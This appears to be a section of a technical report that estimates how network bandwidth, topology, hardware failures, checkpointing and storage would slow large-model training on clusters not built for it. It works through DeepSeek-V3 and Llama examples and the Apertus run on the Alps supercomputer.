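Expert exchange is the heaviest kind of traffic in many recent models. In each expert layer, a token's list of numbers goes out to every expert that the token uses, and the results come back. The backward pass repeats both trips in reverse. The total for a copy of the model is

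4 × experts per token × expert layers × tokens × hidden size × bytes per number

less the small share that stays on the same GPU. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight experts per token in 58 of its 61 layers and has a hidden size of 7,168. With 16-bit numbers, one token causes 26.6 MB of traffic. A GPU that does 400 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic processes about 1,800 such tokens per second, since each needs 6 × 37 billion FLOP. It therefore sends 48 GB per second, almost the full capacity of a 400 Gb/s link. Inside a 72-GPU rack the same traffic takes up about 5% of the bandwidth.

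### A worked example with 671 billion parameters

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters as V3, to show how much more data training moves than inference. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.342 TB. They assume nodes of 72 GPUs and a training step of 10 seconds, which they call a reasonable order of magnitude. They count each node as sending the gradients once and receiving them once per step, but if the nodes exchange gradients in a ring, each sends about 2.68 TB per step and receives as much.

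With a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) link for each of its 72 GPUs, a pod can send 3.6 TB per second, so the exchange takes 0.75 seconds. The table gives the result for slower links and the penalty relative to a 10-second step, which a purpose-built training cluster can reach if its exchange runs entirely in the background.

| Bandwidth between pods | Exchange per step | Penalty factor, no overlap | Penalty factor, full overlap |
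|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s per GPU | 0.75 s | 1.1 | 1 |
| 100 Gb/s per GPU | 3 s | 1.3 | 1 |
| 25 Gb/s per GPU | 12 s | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 Gb/s per GPU | 30 s | 4 | 3 |
| 1 Gb/s per GPU | 300 s | 31 | 30 |
| 1 Gb/s for the whole pod | 21,500 s | 2,150 | 2,150 |

Without overlap, the chips calculate first and then exchange data, so a step takes the sum of the two times. With full overlap, a step takes the longer of the two, so the network slows training only if the exchange takes more than the 10 seconds of calculation. In this example, that happens below about 30 Gb/s per GPU, where each halving of the bandwidth doubles the step time.

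A network with a quarter of the usual bandwidth thus slows training by at most 30% in this example. At 10 Gb/s per GPU the slowdown is serious, but 20,000 chips would still do the work of 5,000 to 6,700. The slowdown becomes prohibitive only at far lower speeds. If the whole pod shares 1 Gb/s, one step takes six hours, and even a short run of 100,000 steps would take 68 years.

A real run falls somewhere between the two columns. The software can start combining the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still working backwards through the earlier ones, and it can send the second half of the all-reduce during the next forward pass. But if the chips process the batch in 16 portions and add up the gradients as they go, the sums are final only during the last portion, which leaves little time for the first half of the all-reduce. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues,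 2025) found that overlapping communication with computation shortened the step by about a fifth for a model with 80 billion parameters on 8,192 AMD processors. Go and colleagues add that overlap can slow the computation, because it competes with communication for the same parts of the chip.

At the bottom of the table, overlap hardly matters. Scher and Thiergart make the same point for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training step takes 6.2 seconds, so a 60-second exchange would make training take roughly ten times as long. They estimate traffic of 131 GB per second in each direction for every copy of the model on 128 GPUs, assuming a central server collects the gradients. Exchanging gradients in a ring doubles this to about 260 GB per second, or 16 Gb/s per GPU. Llama therefore needs half the network speed of the 671-billion-parameter example.

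### Why small nodes change the estimate

A 72-GPU rack can hold the whole training state of the 671-billion-parameter model, so only gradients leave the rack. If each node has eight 80 GB GPUs, each copy of the training state needs at least 17 nodes, and other traffic also has to cross the back-end network. The amount depends on the layout.

One layout spreads the experts over several nodes. Every GPU then sends up to 24 GB per second between nodes, even with DeepSeek's rule that each token goes to at most four nodes, which roughly halves the traffic. Another layout gives each node a few complete layers with all their experts, so only pipeline activations and gradients leave the node. The table compares these layouts at 400 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per GPU and 10 seconds of computing per step.

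| Layout | Sent outside the node or rack, per GPU | Time at 400 Gb/s | Time at 100 Gb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copy in a 72-GPU rack | 37 GB | 0.75 s | 3 s | 30 s |
| 8-GPU nodes, experts spread over nodes | up to 260 GB | 5 s | 21 s | 210 s |
| 8-GPU nodes, complete layers in each node | 29 GB | 0.6 s | 2.3 s | 23 s |

If the experts are spread over nodes, a 100 Gb/s network at least doubles the length of the step. The pipeline layout avoids this, and its traffic per GPU is slightly lower than in the rack because each GPU holds a smaller slice of the model. But with 17 stages and 64 portions per batch, each node is idle a fifth of the time while the pipeline fills and empties. The 61 layers also don't divide evenly among 17 nodes, so nodes with three layers have to wait for those with four. Together these delays give a penalty of about 1.4. On nodes with four 96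 GB GPUs, a sensible pipeline has about 31 stages of two layers, and the penalty is about 1.5.

An assessor who assumes the expert layout would therefore rate a cluster of small nodes at 100 Gb/s half as good as a training cluster, but a competent team using a pipeline could lose less than a third of the performance. The pipeline needs careful engineering, and the nodes need spare memory to hold intermediate results for many portions at once.

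Small nodes also make it easier to overestimate the bandwidth of each exchange. If all eight GPUs in two four-GPU nodes form one ring, the ring crosses between the nodes once in each direction and can use a node's entire bandwidth. If they form two rings that communicate at the same time, each ring gets half. Singh and colleagues therefore estimate each ring's bandwidth by dividing the node's bandwidth by the number of rings that cross its boundary simultaneously, which can't exceed the number of GPUs in the node.

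They tested their formulas by timing every possible layout for a 20-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and a 40-billion-parameter model on 64. Nine of the ten layouts that the formulas ranked highest were among the ten fastest. On larger runs, choosing the layout this way made training 13 to 45% faster than a common standard layout. These results suggest that an assessor can compare layouts on paper, but those rankings were tested on at most 64 GPUs, which is weak evidence about congestion on thousands.

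### Step length and batch size

A step of 10 seconds is generous for a large cluster. The computing time follows from the batch:

computing time = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens per batch ÷ (chips × useful speed)

For Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 million tokens per batch on about 16,000 H100s at 400 TFLOP/s each, this gives 6 seconds per step, close to the 6.2 that Scher and Thiergart use. The 671-billion-parameter model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so its steps are much shorter. A 72-GPU rack needs 1.3 million tokens to stay busy for 10 seconds, so 100 racks would need a batch of 130 million. Avesani and colleagues put typical batches at one to ten million tokens.

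With Llama's 16 million tokens, 100 racks would compute for only 1.2 seconds per step. The exchange would take as long as before, because the gradients still cover all 671 billion parameters. Even with full overlap, the penalty would rise from 1 to 2.4 at 100 Gb/s and from 3 to 24 at 10 Gb/s. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives an extreme case, with about 0.1 seconds of computing and 168 seconds of gradient exchange per step. A cluster that is adequate for a small run can be much too slow for a large run of the same model, even with the same links per chip.

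The owner can enlarge the batch so that the chips do more arithmetic between exchanges. Doubling the batch halves the synchronisation traffic per token, but doesn't reduce pipeline, tensor or expert traffic, because that grows with the number of tokens.

Larger batches eventually waste text. Each step averages the gradients over the batch, and a larger batch makes that average more accurate. Beyond a certain point the extra accuracy no longer lets the model learn much more per step. The batch size around which this happens is the critical batch size. OpenAI researchers proposed a simple approximation in 2018:

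tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. The critical batch size differs between models and tends to rise during training. Few public measurements exist for frontier models.

Suppose the critical batch size is 32 million tokens for the model on 100 racks, so a batch of 16 million is half the critical size. At 100 Gb/s, the owner can enlarge the batch 2.4 times, to 39 million tokens, so that the computing again takes as long as the exchange. By the 2018 formula, the run then needs about 1.5 times as many tokens, so the penalty falls from 2.4 to 1.5. At 10 Gb/s, the owner would have to enlarge the batch 24 times. The penalty would fall from 24 to about 9, and most of it would come from processing extra tokens rather than from waiting for the network. If the critical size were much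 larger than 32 million, the remaining penalty would be smaller, so the assessor should try several values.

Published speed tests are poor evidence of how large a batch can be, because they measure how fast the chips run, not how well a model learns from large batches. Most of the large-scale studies that Singh and colleagues list used batches of 0.5 to 20 million tokens, but a Google speed test on more than 50,000 TPUs used 417 million.

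### Topology and job placement

So far, we have assumed that every chip can communicate with its partner at the full speed of its link. Whether it can depends on the topology, the pattern in which switches and cables connect the nodes.

A fat tree with full bandwidth comes closest, but many owners install fewer links in the upper layers to save money, a common practice in AI clusters (*ARK*, 2026). If the chips below a switch can send four times as much data as its upward links can carry, the network is oversubscribed 4:1.

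The effect on gradient synchronisation depends on the size of the model relative to the rack. Zabreyko and colleagues point out that a ring sends only one stream of data out of each rack, however many of the rack's GPUs belong to it. Their simulated racks have eight nodes of eight GPUs and 16 upward links, a 4:1 ratio of GPUs to links. If every node holds a copy of a small model, the rack has eight rings and needs only eight upward links, so synchronisation is not slowed. If one copy of a large model fills the rack, each of its 64 GPUs belongs to a different ring, so 64 streams share 16 links and synchronisation takes four times as long.

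In the 671-billion-parameter example, each copy also fills a rack, so the full oversubscription ratio applies. A network with 400 Gb/s per GPU has the penalty shown in the 100 Gb/s row of the penalty table at 4:1 oversubscription, and the penalty in the 25 Gb/s row at 16:1. With 10-second steps and good overlap, the penalty is only about 20% even at 16:1.

Expert exchange slows down more when it crosses racks, because every GPU sends to many others. When the exchange covers C racks, (C − 1) ÷ C of the traffic has to cross the upper layer, according to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), which describes a network for inference. With eight racks, that is seven eighths of the traffic, and reordering the transfers doesn't reduce it. Under 4:1 oversubscription, each transfer between racks takes up to four times as long.

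Some links can be overloaded even when the network has enough total capacity. Ordinary switches choose a path for each stream by a fixed calculation on its addresses, regardless of its size. *ARK* describes how two large streams can end up sharing one link's bandwidth while neighbouring links are idle. Zabreyko and colleagues simulated 2,048 GPUs shared by many jobs and found average slowdowns of up to 50% with this kind of routing, even when the network had full bandwidth. When they placed each job's parts close together and gave each ring its own link, the slowest 1% of jobs lost at most 5%, even at 16:1. The owner of a cluster with a single large training run controls both placement and routing, so an assessor should lean towards the better result. However, the study's guarantee of a separate link for each ring doesn't extend to expert exchange.

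The same study shows how much job placement matters. On a network with three layers of switches, the slowest 1% of jobs took 48% longer when the software considered only racks in placing them. With the same chips, cables and jobs, the slowdown was about 2% when the software also considered how the racks were grouped.

On a Dragonfly network, gradient rings work fairly well if the software orders them to cross between groups as rarely as possible. An expert exchange across ten groups would send nine tenths of its data over the long links between groups. If the direct links between two groups are full, the network can send data through a third group, but each message then uses two long links instead of one. The assessor therefore needs to know how many chips a group has and how much data can leave it per second, though measurements on actual machines are better.

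In a torus, each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a grid, and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. Google has used this arrangement for its TPUs for years. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip has six neighbours. Every row is a ring, so gradient synchronisation can use all six links at once. Expert exchange over the whole torus is much slower, because messages to distant chips pass through many others.

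In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096 chips, 512 links carry data in each direction between one half and the other. If every chip sends equally to all others, half the data from the 2,048 chips on each side has to cross those links. Each chip can then send at no more than half the speed of a single link, or a twelfth of the combined speed of its six links. A fat tree with the same total bandwidth per chip wouldn't have this limit. The owner of a torus can avoid much of the loss by confining each expert exchange to a small block of chips.

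Such calculations leave out many details, but *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (2026) reports measurements from a production cluster of about a thousand GPUs that served the GLM-5.1 model to users. The operators changed the wiring from a design called ROFT to one called ZCube and kept the GPUs, software and settings the same. Throughput rose by 15%, and the wait for a first token fell by about 41% for the slowest 1% of requests. The new network also cost a third less, which shows that a more expensive network isn't always faster. These results are for inference, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to training.

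### Reading specifications and traffic logs

The link speed on a data sheet is the easiest number to obtain, but it is often misleading. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) mentions Amazon servers with eight GPUs but only four network cards, so each GPU has half the bandwidth of a card. It also notes that a network built with full bandwidth becomes oversubscribed when links fail. Software can leave bandwidth unused as well. Go and colleagues found this in their tests when they combined tensor and pipeline parallelism, because the programs sent some transfers whole instead of splitting them. The formulas should use the data rate that all chips reach together when they exchange data across the cluster. An inspector can measure this in a few minutes with a standard all-reduce test.

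Average traffic can mislead in the other direction, by making the network look almost idle. In the 671-billion-parameter example, each GPU sends 37 GB in a 10-second step, which averages 30 Gb/s, or less than 8% of the capacity of a 400 Gb/s link. But on a 30 Gb/s link, the exchange would take 10 seconds instead of 0.75, and without overlap the step would take nearly twice as long. The average is only the lowest bandwidth at which perfect overlap could hide the exchange.

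Monitoring equipment can hide the bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained small models on two nodes with a 100 Gb/s link between them and recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. Their graphs show a steady 2 to 3 GB per second, but the software was sending short bursts at close to the link's full 12.5 GB per second. An assessor who wants to know how a slower network would affect a run needs much more frequent measurements, or the times of the individual exchanges from the training software.

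A penalty factor also applies to only one pod size. Each pod sends about twice the size of the gradients regardless of how many chips it has, so each chip in a larger pod sends less. At 10 Gb/s per chip, the exchange in the example takes 30 seconds for a 72-GPU rack. For a pod of 1,152 chips, the size that Google sells for inference, it takes under 2 seconds, and the penalty with full overlap falls from 3 to 1. The pod that Google sells for training has 9,600 chips, more than the 6,144 used to pretrain Beam, so a run of Beam's size would fit inside one pod and wouldn't need the back-end network for training traffic.

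## Estimating losses from failures, storage and shared use

The estimates so far assume that every chip works all the time. In a run that lasts months, some chips break, others slow down, and the rest have to wait for them. This lost time adds to the penalty factor.

### What one broken chip costs

Synchronous training needs every chip at every step, so if one GPU fails, the others can't complete their exchanges and the run stops. The operators then replace the broken server, load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) onto all the chips, and repeat the steps since that checkpoint.

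When a chip fails, an inference fleet loses only the copy of the model running on it. Other copies take over its requests, and a replacement only has to load the weights, which takes less than 60 seconds according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A failure that sets back a 10,000-GPU training run by 20 minutes wastes about 3,300 chip-hours, while losing an eight-GPU inference copy for one minute wastes about 0.13 chip-hours.

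The operator of an inference fleet can therefore tolerate a failure rate that would severely disrupt a large training run, and has little reason to pay for fast checkpoint storage. Scientific supercomputers fall between the two. Like a training run, a simulation stops when one of its nodes fails, but most jobs use a small part of the machine for a short time. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, show that the share of jobs hit by failures can understate their effect. They analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters that many researchers share, with 24,000 GPUs in total. On the larger cluster, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but these jobs accounted for almost 19% of the computing time.

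### How often to save

Saving often costs time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let δ be the time one checkpoint takes, T the interval between checkpoints, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ ÷ T of the time. A failure comes once every M on average and destroys half an interval of work, so repeated work takes up T ÷ 2M. The total is

lost share = δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

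A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where δ ÷ T² = 1 ÷ 2M. Solving for T gives

T = √(2 × δ × M)

The two terms are then equal and add up to √(2δ ÷ M). The interval that makes them equal is called the Young-Daly interval, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006.

If saving a checkpoint takes 60 seconds and a failure occurs every 3 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) = 1,138 seconds, or 19 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work each take 5.3% of the time, about 10.5% together.

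| Case | Checkpoint time | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 60 s | 3 h | 19 min | 10.5% |
| Ten times as many chips | 60 s | 18 min | 6 min | 33% |
| Storage ten times slower | 10 min | 3 h | 1 h | 33% |

Ten times as many chips of the same quality fail ten times as often. Storage that takes ten times as long to save raises the loss by the same amount, because the loss depends only on the ratio of δ to M. If a cluster has both problems, the formula no longer applies and gives a loss of more than 100%, because it assumes that failures are rare compared with saves. A fuller calculation that includes failures during saves leaves about 28% of the time for useful training.

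Restarts come on top. A ten-minute restart every 3 hours costs another 5.6%.

A purpose-built training cluster also loses time to failures, so only the extra loss counts towards the penalty factor. If a good cluster trains usefully 95% of the time and the assessed one 67%, the reliability factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.67, or 1.4. The assessor multiplies the network penalty by this factor. Some utilisation figures, such as the 18% for Beam, already include restarts, so subtracting the usual losses would count restarts twice.

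### Measured failure rates

Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on the larger of the two Meta clusters and 2.3 on the smaller. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes. Both are projections, because the largest jobs in the data used about 4,000 GPUs. The paper also gives 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but the measured rate implies about 29 hours at that size. The measured rate is safer to scale from. The rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 during the year, so an assessor's estimate from a single month's log could be off by a factor of several.

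Meta recorded failures at a larger scale when it trained Llama 3 405B in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, with an unexpected interruption about every three hours. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and it needed significant manual intervention only three times because software handled the rest. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions, which works out to one failure per GPU every 79,000 hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a typical range of 80,000 to 100,000 hours, so an assessor without logs could start from that range and add other hardware and software faults.

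Meta's later figures are better at 32,000 GPUs and much worse at 100,000. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day at 32,000 GPUs, with 95–97% effective training time. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but the paper reports an interruption every 18 minutes. A restart at that size takes up to 10 minutes, partly because connecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. Losing 10 of every 18 minutes leaves only 44% of the time for training. Letting the rest of the run continue without the failed group raises this to 80%.

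The most detailed recent data come from a much smaller cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 servers with 504 GPUs, on which the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup, which makes the cluster's management software, analysed 55 days of monitoring data and 73 days of operating logs. The training job used 60 servers and ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or once every 56 hours on average. Operators stopped the job in some of these cases, so the hardware failed less often.

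Each save took about 18 seconds in the main phase, which gives a Young-Daly interval of 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. The difference is small enough that an assessor doesn't need to know the exact interval. The average loss of 0.98 hours per stop was close to half an interval, which is the loss assumed in the formula. Reloading after each stop took about another 1% of the time, and no large job was running for a further 3.4%. The total loss was roughly 6 to 7%.

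The table puts these cases on the same scale, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Run or cluster | GPUs in the job | Time between stops | Stops per 1,000 servers per day | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 h | 7.1 | about 93% |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 4,096 | 7 h | 6.5 | about 90%, assuming 5-minute saves and restarts |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 3 h | 3.8 | over 90% |
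| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 2.6 h | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| Meta at the largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 min | 6.4 | 44% |

On clusters of up to about 30,000 GPUs, competent operators lose around a tenth of the time or less to failures, so failures alone are a poor reason to rate a cluster as harmless. Failures matter more if the owner wants to finish quickly. Finishing the reference run in 90 days takes about four times as many chips as finishing it in a year, and all of them wait whenever one fails. Both runs have about the same total number of failures, so the faster one wastes about four times as many chip-hours on restarts.

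### Storage and restarts

A checkpoint needs only 12 of the training state's 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips can recreate the 16-bit weights and the gradients. For Solar Open this gives 1.2 TB, and Lablup measured 1.3 TB per save.

Dividing that size by the advertised bandwidth would underestimate the save time. Solar Open's storage can write up to 250 GB per second, enough to finish a save in about 5 seconds. But it averaged 40 GB per second, and saves took 18 to 32 seconds depending on the training phase. Write requests spent 93% of their time waiting in a queue because almost all the servers sent data at once. At 40 GB per second, saving a checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model would take 10 minutes, which is the slow-storage case in the table of examples. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 TB per second, which would save the same checkpoint in 12 seconds.

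An owner can also shorten the pause for each save by having the chips copy their state to the servers' ordinary memory, then resume training while the servers send the copy to storage. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that a job on 12,000 GPUs of their larger cluster could reach 90% effective time if the pause fell from 5 minutes to about 10 seconds. With the 5-minute pause, the failure rate would have to fall from 6.5 to about 1.

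Time lost to restarts is harder to avoid. Loading the checkpoint and training data took Solar Open 33 minutes on average. With one stop every 56 hours, that takes about 1% of the time, but with one every 3 hours it would take 18%. Other operators recover much faster. *MoFa* (2025) uses average recovery times of 141 seconds when only one process has to restart and 307 seconds for a whole job. It is uncertain how much an owner could gain by changing the recovery method, because no published study had compared the methods on the same cluster before *FailBench* (2026) proposed a common test.

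A small test can miss storage problems. Solar Open's servers loaded data normally in tests of two to four servers, but with 60, starting a job took more than 8 hours because their many small reads overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After the teams reorganised the data files and changed the storage settings, startup took less than 8 minutes. An inspector who included the 8-hour delay in the penalty factor would soon have overestimated the loss.

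### Slow chips and silent errors

A slow chip can waste more computing time than a broken one, because it doesn't stop the run and alert the operators. The other chips wait for it whenever they exchange data, so if one server in a thousand runs at 80% of normal speed, every step takes up to 25% longer. Larger jobs are more likely to include such a server, called a straggler. If each server has a 0.1% chance of being slow at any moment, a job on 60 servers has at least one straggler 6% of the time, and a job on 2,048 servers has one 87% of the time.

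Estimates of the losses from stragglers differ. Lablup cites Wu and colleagues, who found stragglers in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and an average delay of about 35%. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who found stragglers in 42.5% of jobs but put the waste at 10.4% of GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to uneven work in the software, which an owner can fix without changing the hardware. Solar Open's operators didn't record the speed of individual steps, and noticed slow servers only when one session ran slower than another.

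Better records make stragglers easier to find. The slowest GPU joins each exchange last, so it spends the least time waiting. Meta's engineers find slow GPUs by comparing waiting times across the run. When a run hangs completely, they trace which GPU the others are waiting for. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused faults, this method identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

Some chips give wrong results without reporting an error. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. An inference fleet could run such servers for a long time without anyone noticing, because an occasional odd answer looks like an ordinary model mistake.

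The worst servers also cause a large share of the other problems. In Lablup's study, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of the large job. Kokolis and colleagues removed 24 servers that failed repeatedly from the larger cluster, about 1% of its servers, and the failure rate of jobs on more than 512 GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. An assessor who estimates the penalty directly from an inference fleet's failure log may therefore overestimate it, because an owner who wanted to train would remove the worst servers first.

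### Spares, time limits and other users

Spare nodes shorten the wait after a failure. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 nodes with four in reserve. Solar Open had three spares for 60 nodes, which was sometimes too few. Its operators often used the spares for small jobs to keep suspect servers out of the main run. Once, restarts failed for hours because nobody had renewed the replacement servers' software licences, so they couldn't join. The owner of a large inference fleet can find spares more easily, by taking them from the capacity that serves users.

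Shared clusters also have scheduling rules that can interrupt or delay training. On Meta's research clusters, a job can run for at most seven days, and a higher-priority job can interrupt it after two hours. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how a Spanish team trained on a new supercomputer that later opened to other users. From then on, every new job had to queue until enough nodes were free, and staff had to resubmit the run by hand after each error.

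Waiting in a queue lengthens the run but uses none of its chip-hours, so it belongs in the estimate of how many chip-hours the owner can get. The penalty factor should include only the restart and any work lost since the last save. With a seven-day limit on each job, a 90-day run needs 13 jobs, and loading for 33 minutes at the start of each takes about 0.3% of the run. The owner can also change the limit or give one job priority over all others.

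Other users' traffic can also slow saves and exchanges. When Kokolis and colleagues flooded their network with many small jobs at once, exchanges ran faster and more evenly if the switches could route data around congested links. An assessor should measure the cluster both in normal use and with other jobs stopped. The second measurement shows what an owner could achieve by stopping other jobs, and the difference between the two shows how much of the slowdown comes from sharing.

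### What to ask the owner for

| Request | What it changes in the penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Failure logs for a year, with the server, the cause and whether a job stopped | Sets M. Ten times as many stops roughly triple the checkpoint loss and increase the restart loss tenfold. |
| Storage bandwidth, measured while all nodes write at once | Sets δ. Four times the bandwidth halves the checkpoint loss. |
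| Loading time after a restart on most of the chips | Adds this time divided by M. |
| Longest uninterrupted job, with its size | Checks M. A long job on many chips rules out a high penalty for failures. |
| Speed of every server in the same short test | Lengthens each step by the ratio of normal to slowest speed, after removing the worst servers. |
| Number of spare nodes and the job rules | Spares reduce waiting after failures. Job rules change the available chip-hours, and the owner can lift them. |

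Estimating losses from failures requires logs that record which failures stopped a job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected about 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or one every three minutes. Effective training time was still 97%, so most of those failures can't have stopped a large run for long.

The longest job is useful because a cluster that fails often is unlikely to run a long job by luck. If failures came every 3 hours on average, a job would have a 0.03% chance of running for 24 hours without one. But the longest job overstates the typical interval between stops. Solar Open's longest session lasted 223 hours, four times the average interval. An inference fleet may also have never run a large job for more than a few hours only because nobody has tried. The assessor can then ask for a test run of a few days on most of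 the chips, or use the failure rates of comparable training clusters.

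## Assessing a scientific supercomputer

Public institutions own most scientific supercomputers and publish a good deal about them, so an assessor can check an estimate against actual training runs. The reports need careful reading because many describe speed tests rather than full runs. A speed test runs the training software for perhaps ten steps, measures the speed and discards the result, whereas a full run trains a model on all of its text and produces a usable model.

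The table lists work by several teams on three machines. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the full run on the Swiss machine Alps. The Aurora rows come from Vooturi and colleagues, the trillion-parameter row from *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, and the last two rows from Singh and colleagues. The FLOP figures assume 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, except for Apertus, where the figure is the team's own published estimate.

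| Machine | Model | Largest job | Text processed | Training arithmetic | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 4,096 GPUs | 15 trillion tokens, complete | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 31% |
| Aurora | 7 billion, 1.3 billion active | 3,072 half-GPUs | 4 trillion tokens, complete | 3 × 10²² FLOP | not given |
| Aurora | 220 billion, 10 billion active | 3,072 half-GPUs, 12,288 in speed tests | 100 billion tokens, then stopped | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | not given |
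| Frontier | 1 trillion | 3,072 half-GPUs | tens of steps | 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP | 32% |
| Frontier | 320 billion | 32,768 half-GPUs | ten steps | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 22% |
| Alps | 60 billion | 6,144 GPUs | ten steps | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23% |

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much training it received. The trillion-parameter test on Frontier used less computation than the complete training of the 7-billion-parameter model on Aurora. Training Apertus took about 200 times as much computation as training the Aurora model, but still only 1/74 of the reference run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

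### Three months of training on Alps

Alps belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Its largest partition has 10,752 GH200 chips in nodes of four. Each chip combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. CSCS and the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus, a multilingual model, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Pretraining on Alps ran from March to early August 2025, starting with the larger model.

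The 70-billion-parameter run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. It used up to 4,096 GPUs at once, but the average works out to about 2,700, or a quarter of the partition. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes 1.1 TB, so each copy of the model needs at least three nodes. The team kept tensor parallelism inside the node and used pipeline and data parallelism between nodes.

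After the engineers fixed the main problems, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. The team measured scaling from 32 to 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens. At 4,096 GPUs, each GPU kept around 80% of its speed.

### What broke

The engineers needed months to reach that speed. Early runs on 2,048 GPUs restarted often, and their speed varied widely even though the model and settings stayed the same. Most of the causes were in the system software and storage.

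The network was slow at large node counts because of a fault in libfabric, the library programs use to communicate over the machine's Slingshot network. Libfabric sent certain small control messages in the same traffic class as bulk data, so the messages waited behind the data when the network was busy. CSCS and its suppliers moved the messages to the proper class, and libfabric has included the fix since version 2.2. Mismatched versions of libfabric and the plug-in that connects it to NVIDIA's communication software also made exchanges unstable, until the staff settled on one tested combination.

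A bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept crashing nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel approved for Alps didn't include it. The engineers put their own version of the fix into the NVIDIA driver, which they could install much faster than a new kernel.

Training jobs also ran out of memory on some GH200 nodes but not others. The GH200's GPU and processor share one memory system, so Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in the GPU's memory, and a driver defect prevented Linux from clearing them. The staff flushed these copies before each job and rejected any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory free, but the copies could build up again during a long run. A later driver fixed the problem.

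Storage was the largest remaining source of variation. Other users' jobs on the same file system slowed Apertus's training unpredictably, so the team moved the training data to flash storage and sent checkpoints to the larger disk system, which handles long sequential writes well. The container images that hold the software were about 20 GB each, and thousands of processes read them at once when a job started. Spreading each image across many disks made jobs start faster. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, an interval it chose using the Young-Daly formula. At the batch size of the scaling test, 250 steps take about 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs.

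Some faults rarely appeared at small scale. In the later reinforcement learning, programs on one node sometimes picked the same random network port and crashed. The chance of such a crash was about 0.6% in a small job and about 78% on 256 nodes, as expected if each node independently had a 0.6% chance. A test on a few nodes would almost certainly have missed the fault.

The engineers also gained speed by changing settings to merge small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones and to shift electrical power from the GPU's memory to its arithmetic units. A custom routine for the model's activation function, a small calculation inside each layer, ran about 20% faster.

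Coles and colleagues conclude that training such a model on a general-purpose academic machine is feasible but takes a lot of sustained engineering. CSCS also had help from NVIDIA and HPE, which built Alps. A less experienced centre without that support might take longer or give up. Most of the faults need fixing only once, though, and many of the fixes are now in publicly available software, so the next owner of a similar machine has less to fix.

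In October 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reported continued pretraining of both models at CSCS, on 2 trillion further tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller. Runs on 1,024 GPUs reached about 5,500 tokens per second per GPU. Only the 8-billion-parameter model can train that fast on this hardware, and its utilisation at that speed is about 27%.

### The penalty factor for Alps

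The measured speed of Apertus gives its utilisation. Each token takes 6 × 70 billion FLOP, and the peak speed of a GH200 is 989 TFLOP/s, so

723 × 6 × 70 × 10⁹ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = 0.31

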